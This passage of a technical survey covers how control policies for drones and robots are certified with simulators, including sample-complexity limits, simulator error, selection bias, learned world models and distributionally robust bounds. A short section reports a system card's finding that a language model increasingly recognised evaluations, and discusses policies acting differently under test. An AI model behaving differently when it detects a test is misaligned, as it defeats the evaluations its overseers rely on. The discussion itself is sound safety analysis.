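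N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, that is 230 samples if p is 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that "always stay safe" has no PAC learning algorithm. They also give two models that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Any policy that is optimal in one has satisfaction probability 0 in the other, where a different policy achieves 1. A developer who optimises a policy in a slightly wrong simulator can therefore get the worst possible policy for the real system.

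A certificate concerns a policy that already exists, so proofs about learning a policy don't rule it out. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study how to certify that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function that assigns each state a non-negative rank. Outside the target, the rank must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. Since ranks cannot fall below zero, the policy must reach the target with probability 1. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition by arithmetic. Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further information about the system, no algorithm can learn or check such a function from a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the confidence.

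Their example has three states, and the only way from the middle state to the target is a rare transition. Until it occurs, the samples fit a model in which the middle state has no exit and no valid ranking exists. An algorithm could still guess a ranking, and in this example the ranks 2, 1 and 0 happen to be valid whenever the rare transition has positive probability. But no single ranking is valid for all models. Suppose a system in state a or b almost always stays there. State a must rank above b if the rare transitions lead from a to b and from b to the target, but below b if they lead from b to a and from a to the target. The samples from these two models are identical until a rare transition occurs, as in Yang and colleagues' pair of environments.

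### Assuming a minimum transition probability

These impossibility results depend on transitions whose probability can be arbitrarily small. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least some known p_min. A transition that never occurs in many attempts is then probably impossible. Daca and colleagues give an example in which a run moves back and forth between two states. If there is an unseen exit to the goal, the probability of reaching the goal is 1 instead of 0.5. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without seeing an exit give 99% confidence that there is none.

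Akshay and colleagues show that p_min also makes their ranking certificate learnable. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples, then compute the expected number of steps to the target from each state in the estimated model and use it as the rank. In that model, the rank falls by exactly one per step on average. Let B be the largest rank. If the absolute errors in all the transition probabilities add up to less than 1/B, they change the average rank after a step by less than one, so the rank still falls on average in the real system and the certificate remains valid. p_min limits how large B can be, and therefore how accurate the estimates must be.

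The number of samples grows exponentially with D, the largest number of transitions on a shortest path to the target. It is polynomial in 2D(2/p_min)^D. For p_min = 0.01, this quantity is 48 million when D is 3 and about 2 × 10²⁴ when D is 10. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether any method can avoid this exponential growth.

The 1/B condition does not involve p_min, and it also applies when the first model is a simulator, even one with missing transitions. The two-state example does not contradict this, because a ranking exists only if every state in the simulator has a route to the target, and an error smaller than 1/B cannot remove those routes. The drone's crashed state has no route back. The condition also assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states, so it does not cover a breakdown for which the simulator has no state.

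Akshay and colleagues computed certificates for seven small models and then altered the transition probabilities to represent the true system. The 1/B condition held in four cases, but the certificate remained valid in all seven. In a 100-state model, B was about 10,667, so the condition required a total error below 0.00009, yet the certificate remained valid with an error of 0.01. They tried only one alteration per model, so a different alteration of the same size might have invalidated a certificate.

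The harder problem is justifying p_min. Daca and colleagues call it a light assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical reactions with known limits on their rates or models whose source code lists the probabilities. But a simulator's source code gives the minimum only for the simulator. If an engineer sets p_min = 0.001 for the drone, 4,603 steps without a crash give 99% confidence that crashing is impossible. The real drone, which crashes once in a million steps, would pass this test 99.5% of the time.

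*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption and states that without it "even infinite data is insufficient to verify an LTL formula". An algorithm that learns a policy can still converge in the limit without this assumption. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) guesses p_min to be 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, collecting more samples each time. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so a user cannot tell whether the current policy is optimal.

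### Limiting the horizon, discounting or assuming the graph

**Limiting the horizon** to H steps makes the ordinary certificate valid again, but the certificate then excludes everything after the last step. How much this matters depends on the requirement. A run that reaches a goal within H steps also reaches it eventually, so a lower bound for the limited requirement is also a lower bound for the unlimited one. This doesn't hold for "always stay safe", because a run that is safe for H steps can still crash later. For "visit the dock infinitely often", the first H steps don't determine whether the run meets the requirement. Repeated use can also bring back the omitted risk. The drone in the example completes a 20-second flight 99.9% of the time, but over a thousand such flights it has a 63% chance of at least one crash.

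**Discounting** gives later events less weight. In a discounted version of "never crash", a crash at step t lowers the score by λ^t, where λ is a number slightly below 1. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) proves that discounted LTL has a PAC learning algorithm, because steps after about log ε / log λ can change the score by at most ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps, so discounting acts as a soft time limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises the argument to any objective for which a long enough initial part of the run determines the value to within a chosen tolerance.

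The resulting score is the satisfaction probability for a mission of random length, which ends with probability 1 − λ at each step. For λ = 0.99, such a mission lasts 100 steps on average, or two seconds of flight. The drone that is certain to crash eventually scores 0.9999. A second drone has a 0.1% chance of crashing on the first step and never crashes after that. It scores lower, at 0.9990, although it has a 99.9% chance of staying safe forever. Ranking the two correctly requires λ above about 0.999, or above 0.999999 if the first drone's crash probability is one in a billion per step. Alur and colleagues identify the same problem in methods that translate LTL into discounted rewards. These methods preserve the best policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

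**A known transition graph**, a complete list of the possible transitions, removes the problem of unseen transitions without requiring a value for p_min. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, credit Fu and Topcu with an early LTL learning method that assumes a known graph. Samples are still needed when a run can end in several ways, as with the drone that either lands or crashes, and rare endings take a long time to observe. The user must also guarantee that the list is complete, which no finite set of runs can confirm.

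In the two-state example, the probability of never crashing is 0 if the graph contains the crash transition and 1 if it doesn't, regardless of the flight data. More generally, if a machine's chance of breaking down in each hour of use stays above some fixed positive level, its probability of running forever without a breakdown is 0, however well it was built. A certificate for such a machine has to state a service life to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

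## Simulator error depends on the policy being certified

A simulator's accuracy depends on the policy being tested, because different policies visit different states. Suppose a drone simulator is exact in open air but ignores the air currents that rotors create near a wall. Within half a metre of a wall, its next-state distribution is off by a total variation distance of 0.01. In a 500-step run, one policy keeps to the middle of a corridor and spends an average of one step near a wall, while another cuts corners and spends an average of 20 steps there. The horizon bound assumes the largest error occurs at every step, so for both policies it allows a gap of 99 percentage points between the simulated and real satisfaction probabilities.

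A sharper bound counts only the errors that a policy meets. In the coupling argument, a simulated run and a real run can separate only at a step where they still share the same state and action. Write e(s, a) for the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions after action a in state s. The runs separate at that step with probability e(s, a), so over a whole run

|p_sim − p_real| ≤ e₀ + E[e(s₀, a₀) + e(s₁, a₁) + … + e(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})].

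The expectation is over the policy's own trajectories, and the bound holds whether those are simulated or real. If the starting states match, the gap can be at most 1 percentage point for the cautious policy and 20 percentage points for the one that cuts corners. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the same kind of bound for expected reward, weighting the error at each state and action by how often the policy visits it.

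Direct comparisons of simulated and real outcomes are rare. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a simulator of stock ordering at a major retailer, mainly using data from a year-long randomised trial of a new ordering policy on about 20,000 products. The simulator replayed the real demand, prices and delivery times, and calculated what the new policy would order and how stock would change. The simulated quantities were then compared with the real ones for each product and week, using a regression in which a slope of 1 means that the simulator has the scale right. The slope was about 0.99 for sales and 0.90 for inventory, but only 0.70 for order size, so accuracy also depends on which quantity a specification involves.

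Wang and colleagues simulated the new policy for every product, including those that the old policy still managed. The simulation matched reality better for products that the new policy had managed, which they take as evidence that fidelity depends on the policy. The comparison cannot establish this, because for the other products it compares simulated decisions of the new policy with real results of the old one, and even a perfect simulator would show a gap there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the difference. Simulating the old policy for the products it managed would have been a cleaner test, because each simulated policy would then have been compared with its own real results.

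### Training in a simulator favours its errors

Developers usually choose the policy to be certified through a long search for high scores in the same simulator used for certification. This search favours any behaviour that scores well, even if the score results from simulator error. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits Koos and colleagues (2010) with the hypothesis that the solutions with the best simulated scores often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

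A simulator can overstate the success rate of the policy a developer selects even if it isn't optimistic overall. Suppose each of 100 candidate policies would satisfy the specification 90% of the time in reality, and the simulator's error varies across policies with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a developer runs each candidate enough times to make sampling error negligible and keeps the best, that policy will on average score about 95% in simulation, five points above its real success rate.

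If the candidates' real success rates also vary, independently of the simulator's errors but with the same standard deviation, the winner scores about 97.1% in simulation and 93.5% in reality. The search has found a better policy, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. Reinforcement learning makes many small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise the simulated score, so it can make the gap between simulated and real success much wider. For example, if simulated feet grip the floor too well, a walking robot may learn a gait that depends on the extra grip.

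Certifying with fresh runs does not remove this optimism, because the runs come from the same simulator. They accurately estimate the simulated 95% but provide no information about the real 90%. The simulator's error could go either way for a controller that an engineer designed without it, but overestimation is more likely for a policy trained in it. When the simulator overestimates, extra simulated runs make a false certificate more likely. An allowance α based on the simulator's typical error would also be too small, since the typical error in the example is two points and the selected policy's error is five.

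*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it scores some policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, when the policies include all those that can change their behaviour over time, a model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same score. A model that misses only some of the differences between policies must therefore also reverse the order of at least one pair. The result does not show that training will find such a pair, or that the reversal will be large. Even correct ranking would not be enough for a certificate, since a simulator can put every policy in the right order and still overstate every satisfaction probability by ten percentage points.

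Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, use the name simulation optimisation bias for this problem. Their informal description is the one above, in which an optimiser exploits a simulator's modelling errors. Their formal definition covers a narrower case. A developer draws n versions of the simulator with random masses, friction coefficients and delays, a technique called domain randomisation, and looks for the policy with the best average score. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the n versions and J(θ) its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

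E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ),

and it is never negative. The policy that is best for the whole distribution is among the candidates, and its expected score on the sampled versions is correct, so the maximum over all candidates is at least as high on average. Muratore and colleagues also show that the best sampled score does not rise, on average, as n grows. They estimate how far a policy has adapted to its particular sample, and use the estimate to decide when to stop training. The policies they obtained for a ball balancer and a cart-pole worked on the physical machines without further training.

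Their definition assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the sampled simulators. Testing a policy on newly drawn simulators would therefore reveal the bias, but not an error that all the simulators share, such as a missing motor delay. A policy can exploit a shared error just as well.

### Choosing the best of several test results

Selection also causes a statistical bias that would exist even if the simulator were perfect. Vincent and colleagues illustrate it with 100 identical policies. A developer tests each with its own batch of runs, computes a bound on its failure probability, and chooses the policy with the lowest bound. Since the policies are identical, their bounds differ only by chance, and the lowest is quite likely to be too low.

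If each of m bounds holds with confidence 1 − δ, the lowest is guaranteed to hold only with confidence (1 − δ)^m. For 20 policies at 95%, that is 36%. To restore the original confidence, the developer computes each bound with the smaller error rate

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m),

which is about 0.26% in this case. A thousand runs without a failure then support an upper bound of 0.59% on the failure probability instead of 0.30%. The formula requires independent batches. If the developer reuses the same random seeds for every policy, the slightly stricter value δ/m applies.

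Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand that had to turn an egg to a target position and orientation. They ran each of 20 fixed movement sequences 30 times, randomly varying the egg's density and friction. From each set of runs they computed an upper bound on the 0.7-quantile of the cost, with a permitted error rate of 20%, and selected the sequence with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound was too low more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound was too low at most 20% of the time.

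A developer can also avoid the correction by choosing a policy with one batch of runs and certifying it with another. The new runs remove the effect of a lucky first batch, but a policy that benefits from a simulator error will benefit from it in every batch.

### Learned world models as test environments

The problem is worse when the simulator is a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, often as video, given the actions of a robot or car. Vincent and colleagues note that their bounds apply to such a model as to any other simulator, so an engineer can compute a valid certificate for a policy inside generated video. The certificate's implications for the real robot depend on whether the video shows the true consequences of that policy's actions.

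*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) argues that developers should certify this property before they use a world model to test anything. Engineers build a conventional simulator from physical laws and can check its parts separately. A world model learns from logged data, in which the actions were chosen by, for example, a human driver. The log supports the model's predictions only for the combinations of situation and action it contains, and a new policy may choose others. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. They propose five levels of evidence. The first requires realistic images, and the second requires that the generated world respond to actions. Higher levels require a declared range of conditions and a time limit within which the responses are valid, a way to tell the model's failures from the policy's,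 and finally a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes.

They applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 short clips. Each model received a commanded manoeuvre and generated video, and a separate network estimated the car's path.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of manoeuvres carried out as commanded | 33% | 54% |
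| Mean deviation from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the deviation exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video than Epona but followed commands less well. This shows that realistic images do not guarantee correct responses, although two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the network that estimated the paths had a mean error of 0.77 metres even on real video. Even Epona stayed within half a lane of the commanded path for only about three seconds, far less time than most driving specifications cover.

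Robot world models also tend to err towards predicting success. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that training demonstrations mostly show successes, so a model may become too optimistic once a policy makes mistakes. To measure this, *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and executed the altered versions to find out which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures as likely successes, and its scores separated successes from failures no better than chance. The share of failures rated as likely successes averaged 50% over four task sets. It was only 2.5% on one of them, but there the model also rated nearly all the successes as failures.

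On the simulated tasks, further training on confirmed failures and successes reduced the 79% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run, but the share of successes the model misjudged rose from 31% to 38%. On a physical robot arm, predictions for failing actions looked like successes 90% of the time after training on successes alone, and 33% of the time after training that included failures.

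*DreamTrue* (2026) shows what this can do to estimated success rates. It compared world models with a conventional physics simulator, which served as the truth, on 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For the existing models, the best-fitting line was

estimated success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

On this line, a policy that never succeeds gets an estimated success rate of 8.7%, while the estimate for a policy that always succeeds is off by less than one point. The errors are therefore largest for the policies that a certificate most needs to reject. Training in such a model adds the selection effect. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors accumulate in long generated runs until some runs show a success that would not have happened, and reinforcement learning that treats these runs as real pushes the policy towards them.

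Some evidence also favours world models. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model's estimated success rates for six robot policies correlated at 0.983 with the real rates, over 90 sessions per policy. This is a strong result for ranking policies, but it leaves two gaps for certification. The estimates could all be too high and still correlate with the real rates. The model also received the action sequences the policies had supplied for those sessions, so the policies did not have to react to generated images, as they would in a full simulation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that such agreement depends on which policies are compared. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

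### Building a simulator for policies that do not exist yet

Dann and colleagues (May 2026) quantify the action-coverage gap. Suppose no policy of interest visits any state-action pair more than κ times as heavily as the training data do. Then the error in expected reward for any of these policies is at most a constant times κ times the simulator's average one-step error on the data. In the corridor example, suppose all the data come from the cautious policy, with one step in 500 near a wall. The policy that cuts corners spends 20 steps there, so κ is at least 20. If a policy can reach a state that never occurs in the data, no finite κ exists and the bound gives no information.

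Dann and colleagues therefore propose to judge a simulator by its worst error over policies instead of its average accuracy:

minimise over simulators the maximum over policies π of |V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)|,

where V_π is the expected reward of π. With the satisfaction probability in place of V_π, the inner maximum is the largest error that any policy's simulated satisfaction probability could contain. An engineer with one finished policy needs only the error for that policy. The maximum matters to whoever builds the simulator, because they don't know which policy training will produce.

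They define a second learning problem in the real system to find the policies that expose errors. The reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that a constant times the highest total reward bounds the worst error over policies. The proof requires that similar states have similar values, which can fail for a pass-or-fail specification at the boundary between passing and failing. Their algorithm trains a policy to seek out prediction errors, collects real data with it, improves the simulator and repeats.

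They tested this on four control tasks. Each method first collected a million steps of data in the "real" environment and then trained a new policy entirely in the learned simulator. The new policy came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks when the data collection sought out errors, but failed on three when a standard method collected data by seeking reward. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, where nothing breaks. On a physical robot, a policy that seeks out the situations with the worst predictions could do a lot of damage.

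### A policy that can tell the simulator from the world

In an extreme case of policy-dependent error, a policy's inputs reveal whether it is in the simulator, perhaps because simulated sensor noise is too regular. The policy follows controller A in the simulator and controller B everywhere else, so simulated runs test only A. Two policies that share A but differ in B produce identical distributions of simulated runs, and no number of runs can distinguish them. If A never fails in simulation, both policies receive the same certificate, even if one always succeeds in the real world and the other always crashes.

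Such a switch can arise by accident. If a neural network has trained only on rendered images, neither training nor testing in the simulator determines how it responds to photographs from a real camera. Engineers expect similar images to lead to similar actions, and they often do, but simulated runs cannot test whether this holds between rendered images and photographs.

There is evidence that language models can sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported increased signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Recognising a test makes it possible for a system to behave differently in it, but does not by itself mean that it will.

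A close match between simulator and reality limits the effect of a policy recognizing which one it is in. The horizon bound holds for every policy, including one that uses its whole input history to tell them apart, provided the per-step error also covers sensor readings. A simulator might be accurate enough for the bound to be useful if the drone senses only its position and speed. For a drone that flies by camera, rendered and real frames almost never match exactly, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any difference.

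## Worst-case guarantees over a set of possible environments

Distributionally robust verification certifies a policy for a set of environments instead of a single simulator. The engineer chooses an ambiguity set, a set of trajectory distributions that should include the real one, and computes the lowest satisfaction probability in the set. If the real distribution is in the set, the real satisfaction probability is at least that value. Vincent and colleagues note that their robust bounds, which tolerate a shift of α, implicitly define such a set.

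Most ambiguity sets are balls containing every distribution within a chosen radius of the simulated one. The choice of distance measure determines which simulator errors the guarantee covers.

### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each outcome. Write P for the simulated trajectory distribution and Q for the real one. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the standard definition

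D_f(Q, P) = average over simulated trajectories of f(Q/P),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation distance. Choosing f(z) = z ln z gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the average of ln(Q/P) over real trajectories.

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst case is easy to find. An f-divergence cannot grow when each trajectory is replaced by its verdict, pass or fail. It is therefore enough to find the largest failure probability q whose two-outcome divergence from the simulated failure probability p is within the radius r. Some distribution in the set attains this q, for example the one that multiplies the probability of every failing trajectory by q/p and that of every other trajectory by (1 − q)/(1 − p). For total variation, the worst case is q = p + r. For the KL divergence, it is the larger solution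 of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

With a simulated failure probability p of 1% and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case failure probability is 6% under total variation and 5.5% under KL. The two results are close only by coincidence and can be further apart at other values of p.

| Simulated failure probability | Worst case, total variation radius 0.05 | Worst case, KL radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
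| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 66% |

A total variation set of radius 0.05 allows up to five percentage points of probability to move from success to failure, however rare failure is in the simulator. A KL set limits how far the probability of a rare failure can rise, and it excludes failures that the simulator can never produce.

An engineer who has only test runs can replace p with its upper confidence bound. If a thousand runs produce no failures, the simulated failure probability is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. With a radius of 0.05, the real failure probability is then at most 5.3% for total variation and 3.3% for KL, at the same confidence.

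The zero in the KL column is valid only if every outcome with positive probability in the real system also has positive probability in the simulator. Otherwise, the KL divergence is infinite. For example, if the real motors can fail but the simulated ones never do, the real system lies outside every KL set of finite radius. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) attributes this problem to f-divergences in general, but total variation distance is an f-divergence and never exceeds 1. Swapping P and Q in the KL divergence also avoids the problem. The worst-case failure probability is then 4.9% if the simulated failure probability is 0, and 7.8% if it is 1%.

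### Wasserstein distance

Like total variation distance, the KL divergence does not account for how far apart two trajectories are, and it is infinite for the earlier pair of deterministic simulators with almost identical friction. The Wasserstein distance handles this case better. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) defines it through couplings, the joint constructions of a simulated and a real run used earlier for the horizon bound. In its simplest version, it is the smallest average distance between paired trajectories over all couplings. If every real flight is 0.1 feet lower than its simulated counterpart, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1 feet.

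A small displacement can still turn a pass into a failure, so a guarantee must account for how narrowly the simulated runs passed, which the robustness value measures. Suppose this value has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving a trajectory by a distance d changes its robustness by at most Ld. For the specification "stay above 60 feet", with distance measured as the largest altitude difference at any moment, L is 1.

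Take a coupling with average distance at most r and choose any margin t above 0. If the real run fails, then either its simulated partner had a robustness value below t, or the two values differ by more than t. In the latter case the trajectories are more than t/L apart. Since their average distance is at most r, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to Lr/t. Therefore

real failure probability ≤ Pr(simulated robustness < t) + Lr/t.

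Suppose 1% of simulated flights fail and the radius is 0.1 feet. The shares of flights with small margins might then give these bounds:

| Margin t | Simulated flights with robustness below t | Lr/t | Bound on real failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 feet | 1.4% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 5 feet | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 feet | 6% | 1% | 7% |

The best of these bounds is 4%. The exact worst case lowers the flights that came closest to failing until the average displacement reaches 0.1 feet. If margins are spread evenly between the values in the table, the exact worst case is about 3.3%. With a finite number of test runs, the engineer must either fix t before the test or correct for choosing the most favourable value, for example by using a 1% error rate for each of five candidate margins.

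A Wasserstein set can include outcomes the simulator never produces, but the farther they are from simulated outcomes, the less probability it allows them. An average displacement of 0.1 feet could mean 0.1 feet in every flight or 100 feet in one flight in a thousand. If the motors cut out in 39% of real flights and the drone falls at least 40 feet each time, the distance is about 16 feet or more, so a radius of 0.1 feet excludes that system. If the distance combines feet with degrees of tilt, the result also depends on the units. For a requirement with no natural margin, such as "the gripper never drops the egg", there may be no useful Lipschitz constant.

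Small errors can also grow during a run. Suppose the simulator misplaces the drone by up to 0.1 millimetres at each step. If the controlled drone shrinks differences by 1% per step, the simulated and real runs stay within about 10 millimetres of each other over 500 steps. If differences grow by 1% per step, the gap can reach 1.4 metres. A feedback policy that corrects disturbances therefore makes the Wasserstein guarantee much more useful.

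### Sets over whole runs and sets over single steps

A set over whole trajectories works with any simulator, because the calculation uses only the verdicts or robustness values of the test runs. But its radius is hard to relate to anything physical. Engineers can more easily judge the mismatch at a single step, such as how far the distribution of gusts might differ from the assumed one.

A bound on the KL divergence per step gives a bound for the whole run, because KL divergences add up over the steps. This works well for small, steady errors. For the earlier drone with a tiny unmodelled drift, the divergence is about 0.000003 per step and 0.0016 over 500 steps. If the simulated failure probability is 1%, the worst-case real failure probability is 1.6%, compared with 40% from the horizon bound. But the KL method gives no bound for a drone whose motors can fail in reality but not in the simulator.

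In a step-based ambiguity set, errors at different steps may or may not be linked. The set is rectangular if the distribution at one state and time does not restrict the distributions at others, so that the set contains every combination of the distributions allowed at each state and time. A drone's unknown payload mass does not fit this description because it stays the same throughout a flight, whereas a rectangular set would allow it to be heavy during the climb and light during the descent.

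Rectangularity can make a guarantee much more pessimistic. Suppose a drone must pass two gates in a steady wind that blows from either the east or the west. An east wind causes a 10% chance of failure at the first gate and none at the second, while a west wind causes none at the first and 10% at the second. The true worst-case failure probability is 10%. A rectangular set also includes winds that change direction between the gates, which raises the worst case to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The guarantee is still valid because the set includes both steady winds.

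In return, rectangularity allows a calculation that works backwards from the last step. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) describes this calculation as a game between a controller and an imaginary opponent, often called nature. The next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u the control action and w a random disturbance. At each step the controller picks u, and nature, having seen u, picks the distribution of w from an ambiguity set to try to drive the system out of a safe region.

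Let v_t(x) be the worst-case probability of staying safe from step t onwards. At the final step it is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside. At earlier steps it is 0 outside the region, and inside it

v_t(x) = max over actions u of min over disturbance distributions μ of the average of v_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)).

To verify an existing policy, one replaces the maximum with the action that the policy takes. Yang proves that, under standard continuity and compactness conditions, an optimal controller can choose each action deterministically from the current state and time alone.

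Nature's choices pass through the equation f, which can make the result less pessimistic than the horizon bound. The earlier drone, for example, recovers from almost every unmodelled jolt. If the ambiguity set allows jolts only up to their real frequency, nature can jolt the drone but cannot make it crash directly. The calculation accounts for the policy's recovery, so it gives about 0.5% instead of the horizon bound's 39%, but this improvement depends on f describing the recovery correctly.

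Yang's ambiguity set contains all distributions on a given range whose mean and variance are close enough to estimated values. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses a Wasserstein ball around an assumed disturbance distribution at each step. The paper argues that the ball uses more information from the assumed distribution than moment constraints do, and covers a wider range of relevant distributions than many f-divergences do.

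Yang tested the method on a simulated cooling system that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes. Both controllers aimed for at least a 95% chance of staying in range. With an ordinary design, based on a disturbance distribution with half the true variance, the temperature left the range in 1,365 of 10,000 runs, a success rate of 86.35%. With the robust design, it left the range in 5 of 10,000 runs. Yang reports this as a probability of 0.995, but the correct figure is 0.9995. The robust design exceeded its 95% target because the test disturbance was not the worst in the set.

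The system had one state variable. Yang notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a quadrotor model commonly has twelve. The method also requires a program that can evaluate f at chosen states and disturbances, whereas a certificate based on counting requires only complete runs.

### Uncertain starting states

Ambiguity sets can also cover the distribution of starting states. If the real density of starting states is nowhere more than κ times the density used in the test, the real failure probability is at most κ times the failure probability under the test distribution.

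Curcio, Cao and Caccamo propose using the size of the certified operating region as an indicator of a policy's quality before deployment. Their region for a quadrotor was 224 times the size of one certified mathematically, but their certificate allows failure from 1% of starting states. A part of their region as large as the mathematically certified one makes up only 0.45% of the whole, so the policy could fail throughout that part and still meet the certificate. Such failure is unlikely near the centre because training starts from a small region.

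Even knowing the exact distribution of each starting quantity may not be enough if the dependence between them is unknown. Suppose a drone fails only when its starting speed and tilt are both high, and each is high 5% of the time. The failure probability is 0.25% if the two are independent, but 5% if they are always high together. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives a method for propagating partial information about each input's distribution and the dependence between inputs through a neural network. The resulting bounds on a safety probability are guaranteed to hold for every input distribution consistent with that information. They apply to one pass through the network, and do not yet cover a full run, in which the policy acts hundreds of times.

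In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023) combine an ambiguity set for starting states with a search for poorly understood ones. They train several small networks to predict a run's score from its starting state. The largest and smallest predictions serve as upper and lower estimates, which together form an imprecise neural network. Training penalises scores outside the interval between these estimates and adds a penalty of β times the interval's width.

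The search has 20 rounds. In each round, a verification program called Sherlock searches for the starting state where the interval is widest, the simulator runs the policy from 200 states around it, and the networks train again on all the data. Sherlock then finds the lowest estimate in the explored regions. Subtracting λβ from it gives a lower bound on the score, which should hold with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The experiments used λ = 20, for a target of 95%. If the score is the robustness value of an STL formula, a positive bound means the policy satisfies the formula with at least that probability.

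The guarantee is meant to hold for every starting distribution that draws a share 1 − α of starts from a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions and the remaining share α from any distribution.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robots from the MuJoCo suite, with up to 47 input dimensions, using about 4,200 runs for each. When they checked 20,000 uniformly drawn starting states per robot, at least 99.1% of scores were above the predicted lower bound. They also compared the intervals with those from standard conformal prediction, which assumes that test and calibration data come from the same distribution. Under a changed starting distribution, the conformal intervals contained fewer than 95% of scores for six of the ten robots, while the imprecise networks' intervals contained at least 99% for all ten. This is only weak evidence about the effect of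 the change, because the conformal intervals also fell below 95% for four robots when the distribution stayed the same. The imprecise networks' higher coverage often came from wider intervals, about 35 times wider for the inverted pendulum.

The theorem is also weaker than it appears from these results. It assumes that training minimises the average penalty under the worst distribution in the family. The family allows a share α of starts to come from anywhere, including states that the simulator never tried. Real training minimises the penalty on a finite sample, and the theorem includes neither the number of runs nor a confidence level. The tests used the uniform distribution, which belongs to the family but need not be its worst member. The method therefore produces a useful estimate that held up well in simulation, but not a satisfaction certificate in the sense used so far.

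### Reporting the largest tolerated radius

The main objection to worst-case guarantees is that somebody has to choose the radius, just as somebody has to choose α. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the radius is often not known exactly beforehand and treat it as a parameter for making their method more robust, as is common in robust control. Boskos and colleagues instead calculate a radius from data on the real system, so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. A later section covers such measurements.

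A common response is to report the largest radius at which the policy still meets its requirement, like the largest tolerable α calculated earlier. For 1,000 simulated runs without a failure and a 2% limit on the real failure probability, that α is 0.017, which is also the largest total variation radius, and the largest KL radius is 0.021. Reporting both radii does not lower the confidence level, because the results for all radii follow from the same bound on the simulated failure probability.

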